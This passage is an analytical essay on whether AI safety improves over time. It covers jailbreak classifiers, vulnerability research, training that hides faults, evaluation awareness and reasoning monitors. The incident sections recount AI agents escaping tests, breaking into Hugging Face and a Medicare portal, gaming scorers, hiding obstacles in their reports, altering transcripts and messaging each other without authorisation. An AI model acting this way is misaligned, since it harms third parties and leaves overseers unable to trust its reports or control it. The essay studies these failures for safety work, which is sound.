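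Sun and colleagues used the same general method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But they chose the training examples separately for each model, based on what was difficult for it, and training on randomly chosen examples did not stabilize. The method transferred from one model to the next, but they had to redo some of the work of applying it.

### Do old fixes cover new failures?

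In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, posted on the blog Windows on Theory in early 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable. He bases this on several measures, including how well models follow their developer's written rules. But he thinks the improvement is too slow for the growing stakes. Models still deceive people, give in to attackers and find ways to earn rewards without doing the intended task, and they are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

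As the title makes clear, Barak's graphs illustrate his intuitions and contain no data. Companies have since reported some results about their own models that fit his view. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 has a lower overall rate of undesirable behaviour than Sonnet 4.6, even though it can do more by itself. According to Goel, Anthropic also says that the model behind Fable 5.2 matched or outperformed recent versions on most measures of alignment.

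OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 are less encouraging. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading and tasks harder with each model. Holding a score steady on a stronger model is an achievement only if the test still measures the same thing, and growing evaluation awareness makes that doubtful.

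A more pessimistic view is that new abilities bring new kinds of failure, which existing fixes don't cover. Developers' choice of tests gives this some support. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT followed instructions, made things up, or produced toxic or biased text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether agents respect restrictions and whether they communicate with other agents when they shouldn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later, has a page headed "Blocker Deception", a heading that doesn't appear in the alignment chapter of the earlier card.

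New headings can make the change look larger than it is. A model that hides an obstacle from its user is being dishonest, and dishonesty was already on Barak's list of unsolved problems. Unauthorised messages between agents are a better example of something new, because a chatbot talking to one person has no other agents to contact. Barak says alignment research has to move beyond one model's behaviour in one conversation and deal with vast numbers of agents.

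Known kinds of failure can become rarer without the total failure rate falling. Suppose each generation of models halves the rate of every known kind of failure but adds a new kind, which starts at one per million tasks. The total rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 per million and levels off near 2, even though the original kind falls to an eighth of its initial rate after three generations. If each new kind also does twice as much harm as the one before, total harm eventually doubles with every generation. In both cases, someone who tracks a fixed list of failures would see steady progress because the list leaves out the new kinds.

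Both views can therefore be right about the same models. For common faults within one family of models, the evidence suggests that developers keep much of what they learn from one version to the next, although most of that evidence comes from their own reports. The change from chatbots to reasoning models undid some earlier safety gains, which researchers then partly restored with less loss of reasoning ability. Researchers have had less time to learn about large groups of agents, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can already coordinate more than 1,000 of them. Barak expects progress to take many rounds of experiments and doubts that one clever idea will be enough. If a round takes three months and a company replaces its leading model every 75 days, the results will describe a model it has already replaced.

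## What happens to safety costs when the threat adapts?

Once engineers understood the fatigue cracks that tore open the Aloha Airlines 737, they could protect every aircraft of that design, and the repair didn't cause cracks to appear somewhere else. But people trying to misuse an AI model would keep changing their methods even if the company kept the same model in service for ten years. They are an adaptive threat, meaning a source of harm that changes in response to the defence, like a burglar who finds a new lock on the front door and tries the window. A model that itself worked against its tests would be another. Because the threat keeps changing, a defender can get better at building each defence and still spend more every year.

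### The break-even point

Suppose a year's experience multiplies the cost of a fixed defence by f. Over the same year, attackers' progress multiplies the amount of defence needed to keep the same safety level by g. The total cost changes by a factor of f × g, so it rises whenever

g > 1/f

If experience cuts the cost of each unit of safety effort by 20% a year (f = 0.8), the total cost rises if attackers' progress raises the required effort by more than 25% a year. A developer that spends $10 million this year would need $10.4 million next year if the required effort grew by 30%, and $9.6 million if it grew by 20%. After ten years at those rates, the annual cost would be about $14.8 million in the first case and $6.6 million in the second.

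A constant saving of 20% a year is hard to sustain, because a learning curve lowers cost with each doubling of cumulative output, however long the doubling takes. A defender with constant output doubles its cumulative output in the first year, but needs two more years for the second doubling and four more for the third. Suppose each doubling cuts this defender's costs by 20%, while attackers raise the required effort by only 10% a year. The total cost falls to 85% of its original level by the third year, then starts to rise, and by the tenth year is 12% above where it began. To keep up with attackers who improve by a steady percentage, the defender's cumulative output has to grow by a steady percentage too. The number of queries an AI company handles may grow that fast for a while, but the number of large models it trains is less likely to.

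### Does software become more secure with age?

Software developers have decades of experience with adaptive threats. If they keep fixing a program's vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and otherwise leave the program alone, the remaining vulnerabilities should become harder to find.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this effect in a public database of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003. For four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he counted the flaws found in each quarter after release. He found no reliable decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. His most optimistic analysis, which he thought overstated the improvement, implied that people find half of the remaining flaws in roughly three years (the paper says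 2.5 in one place and 3.5 in another).

Rescorla also questioned whether publishing a flaw together with its repair does more good than harm. Publication tells attackers where the flaw is, and many users install repairs late. Let C_pub be the damage that attackers do after publication, and C_priv the extra damage they do if they find the flaw first and exploit it secretly. If p is the probability that they would have found it by themselves, publication reduces the expected damage only when

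p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if secret use would add a quarter to the damage, publication helps only when p is above 80%. The result depends heavily on how quickly users install fixes, and Rescorla notes that automatic updates would make publication more attractive. Aviation doesn't have this problem, because telling airlines about a crack doesn't make cracks in other planes grow faster.

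*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. It traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years to the versions in which they first appeared. The first version studied already contained 87 of them, and reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. At least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first, so the improvement fits the condition of a stable design.

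The improvement was slow, even in a project that cared so much about security. The median original flaw went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of the original flaws had still not been found at the end. Ozment had earlier estimated a faster decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but later told readers to use the newer analysis instead. The developers also kept adding flaws along with new code. Code added in the second version studied had almost four times as many reported flaws per line as the original code, though it included new security functions that may have attracted more scrutiny.

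Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching for flaws. If effort stayed constant, the fall from 58 reports to 28 means an original flaw became about twice as hard to find. If half the searchers moved on to other software, the code may have been no harder to attack than before.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. It covered 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time, but newly written code was not consistently safer than code from earlier years. The gains apparently came more from repairing old code than from programmers learning to write better code. Some of the decline may also be due to flaws in recent versions that nobody has had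 time to find. A tenth of the OpenBSD flaws had survived for more than seven years.

Better methods of finding flaws can reverse much of the apparent progress. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which must have been in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. According to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*, one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with the same model, compared with an average of about 180 a year in Shi and colleagues' data. The two counts may not define a vulnerability in the same way, but they suggest that Firefox had become safer mainly against the search methods of its time.

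### The cost of Anthropic's classifiers

These software studies count flaws but don't measure the cost of preventing them. Anthropic has published cost and failure figures for one of its defences against misuse. Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but people can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a given field. Anthropic worries most about these because somebody without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to build a chemical or biological weapon.

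*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses separate, smaller models, called classifiers, to check what users ask and what the main model answers. The classifiers block anything they judge harmful. To train them, the researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and a language model generates many examples of each. When a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the list and generate new examples, which makes the defence cheaper to adapt.

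Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version, which was not the one tested in those 3,000 hours, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer queries by 23.7%. In an automated test, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

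*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing uncovered ways to get past this kind of defence. The attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered its score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. The researchers were still concerned, because the gap between those scores suggested that attackers could find methods that weakened the model less.

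Anthropic's first fix was a classifier that evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it. It used about 50% more compute than the previous generation because a larger model had to process the answers. Two redesigns then greatly reduced the compute required.

In the first redesign, a small classifier reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a stronger one. Only the stronger classifier can block an answer, so it is acceptable for the small one to raise many false alarms. This design, more efficient software and newer models together cut the cost 5.4-fold.

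The second redesign replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the main model already computes while it writes. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the two then classify it jointly. This works well partly because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The shared weaknesses that Butler and Finelli worried about in backup software are therefore less of a problem here, though they don't disappear. The final system uses less than a fortieth of the computation that the first repair needed.

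| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| First repair | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight test questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the previous generation raised the compute needed to run the model by the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would raise it by about 0.8%.

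Most of the drop in refusals came before the redesigns. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the rate was already down to 0.073% in their rebuilt version of the older system. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

The number of vulnerabilities is too small to rank the systems reliably. If the first repair had been no safer than the previous generation, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in four. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no safer than the old one, testers would find so few only about one time in twenty. The calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent and the testers as equally skilled, and neither is quite true. For the last two systems, Anthropic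 gave testers sample questions and raised the top reward to $35,000, which probably made them more effective. The systems also protected different Claude models.

In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-classifier system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could create vulnerabilities even when the classifiers worked correctly.

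### Redesign or experience?

On an 80% learning curve, costs fall 40-fold only after cumulative output has doubled 16 or 17 times, a growth of about 90,000-fold. Anthropic achieved a 40-fold reduction with two redesigns. Its classifiers checked many queries in the meantime, but checking more with the same classifier would not have produced a probe.

Some of the saving came from progress in AI generally. Rebuilding the stronger classifier on a newer model and running it more efficiently cut the cost threefold by itself. Safety can become cheaper when a supplier improves a component, and here the improvement came from the same company's work on capability.

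Experience still helped, because attacks showed the engineers what to fix. About 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks also let them compare probes with classifiers before using either to protect a model. Costs followed a similar path to those of sulphur scrubbers, which became more expensive while developers learned what reliable operation required, and then became cheaper. But sulphur dioxide doesn't change in response to a better scrubber, so engineers who solved the corrosion problem could expect it to stay solved.

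By Anthropic's measurements, the safety level improved while the cost fell. That would put the company well ahead of break-even, since attackers would have had to raise the required effort almost 29-fold to cancel the saving from the previous generation to the final system. This is less reassuring as a forecast, because nobody can save 23% of inference cost again once the whole defence costs less than 1%, whereas attackers can go on improving. The measured safety level also applies only to the people who attacked each system during its test, with the methods they knew. A safety rating against attackers therefore needs a date, unlike a rating against metal fatigue, which can hold for as long as the design and its use stay the same.

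### How much effort does an attack take?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, examined several companies' safeguards in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Its testers compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. They needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long.

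Part of that difference arose because the testers attacked the first model through a weakness that others had already published, but had to invent a new attack for the second. If somebody published the new attack, other people might need only minutes to use it, until the developer repaired the weakness. An attack can therefore be hard to discover but easy to reuse, like an error-correcting code. A determined group could also afford seven hours of an expert's time, which would cost about $1,400 at $200 an hour, compared with $33 for ten minutes. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, however.

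Its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined. Companies have concentrated their defences on biological misuse, and the testers found much less progress in other areas. Some systems still gave way to simple, widely available attacks. Biological weapons may also be easier to guard against than most threats, because the topic has few legitimate uses. A filter for cyberattacks has to let through requests from the many programmers who study the same flaws to repair them.

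More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This suggests that safeguards will not improve automatically as companies build better models.

Attackers can also avoid a company's safeguards altogether by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. They can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the best closed models therefore mainly give governments and companies time to prepare for others to have the same capability. Society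 would still have to pay for that preparation even if the safeguards became free.

### Better tools for both sides

The institute also measured how AI models improve at the kind of work attackers do, using cybersecurity tasks ranked by how long they would take a human expert. In early 2023, models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes without help, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks of more than an hour. The institute estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling at least every eight months, or growing at least 2.8-fold a year.

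That figure can't go straight into the break-even formula, because a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily make defence twice as expensive. For a defender whose costs fall by 20% a year, the total cost rises if each eight-month doubling raises the required effort by more than about 16%. The institute does not estimate how much the required effort rises, and its tests measure skills that defenders can also use.

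How faster searching shifts the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who acts first. Rescorla cites an argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each of which takes an average of 100,000 hours to find. Someone looking for any flaw will find one in about 100 hours. A defender who searches for 100,000 hours and repairs every flaw they find will remove about 63% of them. An attacker will then need about 270 hours to find one, so the defender's 100,000 hours of work add about 170 hours to the attacker's search.

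Now suppose AI makes everyone's search 1,000 times faster. The defender can do 700,000 hours' worth of searching in 700 hours, which leaves about one flaw in the program. But until then, an attacker can find a first flaw in about six minutes. Faster searching therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, if the program doesn't change. All flaws are equally easy to find in this example, which favors the defender. In real software, obscure flaws remain longest, and every new version adds more flaws.

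Defenders also have to repair what they find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. It knew of repairs for only 629 of them, or about 12%. Maintainers may not have had time to repair some of the others, or may have repaired them without telling Anthropic, but finding flaws has become faster than fixing them.

As in McNerney and colleagues' model, the part that improves most slowly then limits how far the total cost can fall. If finding a flaw once took 100 hours and now takes one, while repairing it still takes 10, the defender's work per flaw drops from 110 hours to 11. Even if finding flaws took no time, the defender would save only one more hour, because repair takes the other 10. An attacker saves the same time on the search and doesn't have to repair anything.

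## Are AI failures visible enough to learn from?

Faults in a trained model are harder to find than flaws in an ordinary program, which stay the same while people look for them. A model may behave better during a test than in use, and training can remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. AI developers might therefore get steadily better at fixing the mistakes they notice while learning nothing about the rest.

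### When trial and error breaks down

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and try again. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this loop works for alignment, people will probably fix the problems and survive. He concludes that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction should focus on cases where it doesn't work. Two were already familiar: a sudden jump in ability that allows no second attempt, and a model that behaves well to deceive its developers. Wentworth considers these the most obviously dangerous cases but expects the loop to fail more reliably for duller reasons.

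Imagine an executive who pays software developers whenever fewer error messages appear on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth sees the same weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. It fixes some faults but also selects for those that people systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model is not very capable and does not intend to hide anything.

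The loop also fails when nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator would not prompt them to. A model could suggest what to ask, but people may be unable to judge its advice. A medieval lord watching a stranger mix gunpowder, for example, could not tell whether to believe the adviser who says it will explode or the one who says it gives visions of distant places.

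Even a well-informed tester may measure the wrong thing. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano, in which someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can learn by trial and error which arguments persuade Bob, because his vote is easy to observe, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants. Similarly, police can lower reported crime by discouraging complaints, and anyone who watches only the reports will think the policy works.

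Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. He thereby concedes that disasters often expose hidden problems, so his conclusion depends on how bad the first visible disaster would be.

Critics have also replied that how well the loop works is usually a matter of degree. Feedback can be fast or slow, clear or vague, and people can sometimes restate a hard problem so that they can work on it by trial and error. One such problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Researchers can't yet test a solution on a model that far exceeds human ability, but they can propose a training method, look for a case in which the model would learn to tell people what they want to hear, and revise the proposal. Interpretability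 researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network, try to make hidden faults visible more directly. Most technical progress comes from iteration, so effort may achieve more on problems whose failures are nearly visible than on those where feedback seems impossible.

History partly supports this reply. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs rested on chemistry and came about a decade before other scientists reported the ozone hole. Workers making the lead additive for petrol died of poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned about exhaust fumes the next year, although Wentworth's own historical example is leaded petrol, whose harm he says took decades of use to appear. Some people knew what to look for but lacked the measurements that would have settled the argument, and the industry had little reason to make them.

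### How training can hide faults

Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which graders can see 80. Training removes 90% of the visible faults, because graders mark them down. It also removes 10% of the hidden ones, which sometimes disappear along with a visible fault. The graders now see 8 faults instead of 80, a fall of 90%. But 18 hidden faults remain too, so the true number has fallen from 100 to 26, or by 74%. Further rounds of the same training widen the gap:

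| Rounds of training | Visible faults | Hidden faults | All faults | Fall in all faults during the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14% |

After three rounds, visible faults have fallen a thousandfold, but total faults have fallen less than sevenfold. A developer who tracked only visible faults would see them fall by 90% each round, with no sign that progress on the total had almost stopped.

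The example assumes that a visible fault either stays visible or is fixed. Wentworth's executive has a worse problem, because his developers turn visible errors into hidden ones. If a quarter of the 72 faults that seem to be fixed in the first round are only hidden, 44 faults remain, 36 of them hidden, and the graders still see 8.

A second check that works differently can help estimate how many faults the graders miss. Suppose the graders find 80 faults and auditors find 50, of which 40 are among the graders' 80. The graders caught 80% of the auditors' sample, so they probably caught about 80% of all faults, which puts the total at about 100. But if the auditors overlook the same kinds of fault as the graders, all 50 will be among the 80, and the estimated total will be 80 however many faults both groups missed.

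OpenAI found a real case of training that rewarded hidden faults. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent gained access to the original and copied it, and the grader gave it a high reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. This kind of cheating became more common as the run went on, but OpenAI established the trend only when it reviewed the records after a serious incident.

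The same review showed how a simple count can mislead. OpenAI's technical report says that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during one run, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The report also says that the company has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, meaning tricks that earn a reward without doing the task as intended. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how many hacks the company has not observed.

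### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness can lower the observed failure rate even if training removes no faults. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a fifth of its tests, its failure rate across all tests is 8%. If a later version recognises four-fifths, the observed rate falls to 2%, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it takes to be real.

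In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, but the trained models also mentioned more often that somebody might be testing them. Further experiments suggested that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

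The reasoning that models write before they act gives developers a second source of evidence. A monitor that reads this reasoning can detect that the model planned to cheat, even when a grader sees only a correct answer. This works best if developers don't base rewards on the reasoning. If they penalised suspicious reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looks innocent, just as it favours faults that graders miss.

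Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. They suggest this is one reason why agents that were trying to fool an automatic scorer made no effort to disguise their reasoning. In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. This matters more than it would have a year earlier, because OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing.

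### Three break-ins

In 2026, AI agents from two companies broke into real computer systems, and people found out, stopped them and published accounts of what happened. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that AI failures will stay hidden.

The largest case began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk and Cotra, of the testing organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained access to production systems and some private data.

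In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the restriction and opened non-public files. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

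Anthropic's models were also taking security tests. The models were told in their instructions that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into the real systems of three organisations during six test runs.

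| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer discovers its models' role | 20 July | 11 August | 24 July |
| Developer contacts those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public learns of the developer's role | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| Longest time from break-in to discovery | 9 days | 54 days | About three months |
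| Time from discovery to public disclosure | 1 day | 44 days | 6 days |

### Who noticed, and when?

Hugging Face detected its intruders and announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said his government would investigate why its systems had missed the intrusion. Both failures might have stayed unknown without the developers' own searches.

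The nine-day figure for OpenAI's delay also omits the warnings before the attack. In late May, eight weeks before the public disclosure, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not realise at the time that the agents' communication was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on them.

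These faults were visible in that people or instruments had detected them, but OpenAI still had to connect the observations and decide that they mattered, which NASA had failed to do with falling foam. OpenAI also had monitors for written reasoning but had not applied them to these tests. Using an existing monitor in more places is much easier than inventing one. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

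### What could investigators learn?

A failure by an AI agent leaves far more evidence than most crashes do. Investigators can read the agent's messages, the commands it ran and often its reasoning. They can also repeat the circumstances thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, which aircraft investigators can't do with a flight. When OpenAI ran tests like this after the Hugging Face attack, it found that giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce its tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold.

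The records also pointed to causes that OpenAI could address. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and that more time to reason made them more likely to join in. It responded by rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and by training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

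The investigations agree less on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes attempts to find solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had the required answer. These agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

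Even extensive records can be incomplete or unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined. The changes they saw were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. OpenAI also limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, and the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves or study how training had produced its behaviour.

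Reading the evidence was expensive too. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI models to analyse them, though they describe the models as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits over the six days, or about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts, though the credits also covered other experiments. This part of the cost of safety could fall as models become cheaper and better at reading logs. But a cheaper model that overlooks the same signs as the original monitors would not find what they missed.

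### Did the lessons reach other people?

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 test runs and found the six break-ins, about one in 23,500. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover failures that had gone unnoticed since April. OpenAI found the Medicare case through a similar review of its own records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has extended its search back to November 2025.

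These reviews show that stored records can reveal old failures, which is seldom possible for near misses that leave no trace. But reviewers have to know what to search for. Unauthorised internet access is easy to define. It would be harder to search for advice that is subtly worse than it should be, or for a case like the fusion design, where the problem was a question nobody asked.

Reporting was much less dependable. OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised and told an Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people even when information is incomplete. TechRadar also notes that how the agent gained access was still not public, which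 limited what operators of similar portals could learn.

Companies that report voluntarily also have some control over what the reports say. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the independent report, although Wijk and colleagues say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

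### How representative were these failures?

All three cases were easily survivable, and the Australian government called the effects of the Medicare breach relatively minor. All three also happened during testing. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the developers had switched off safeguards that they use in their public products, so the number of break-ins is weak evidence of how often those products would do the same. But the experience applies directly to future tests, where developers may again give powerful models more freedom than the public versions have. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

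In the Anthropic tests, a form of evaluation awareness also led to real harm. Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that its target was real. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic sees grounds for cautious optimism but warns against treating three different incidents as a controlled comparison. Even a model that avoids harm when it recognises that a situation is real could still cause harm if it mistakes the situation for a simulation.

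The cases also don't show how developers would fare against a model that deliberately deceived them. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to fool an automatic scorer, but neither investigation found much sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. The agents often wrote plainly in their reasoning that they were acting outside their task, and investigators relied on those statements to explain the attack. A model that hid its aims from people would leave a less revealing record, and the delays of nine days, 54 days and three months don't indicate how long it would take to discover the deception.

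## What if the decisive failure cannot be survived?

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the organisations their models had attacked could investigate, change their systems and carry on. Every learning curve depends on being able to continue after a failure, as a shipyard can build a better second hull after its first one cracks. If an AI system defeated humanity as a whole, nobody could apply the lesson.

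In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. People have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and reactor explosions by trial and error, because these have happened many times and humanity has survived them all. Bostrom argues that trial and error is unworkable for existential risks, and that societies have to anticipate them and pay for prevention without ever having seen an example.

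Some scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made this reasoning central to the debate about AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. His pessimism comes mostly from the lack of retries, since he says that ordinary science could overcome every difficulty he lists if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

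Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, develop the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They divide AI development into the period Before any AI system or group of systems can kill everyone, and the period After, when at least one could if it preferred to. Developers can experiment safely only Before, since a failed experiment After might kill everyone. But alignment matters most After, so any method developers rely on will have to work in conditions where nobody has tried it.

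Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country. To find out whether he would abuse his power, you first make him the mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or deny him the real job. He also has no army yet, so you haven't learned whether he would use one to intimidate parliament.

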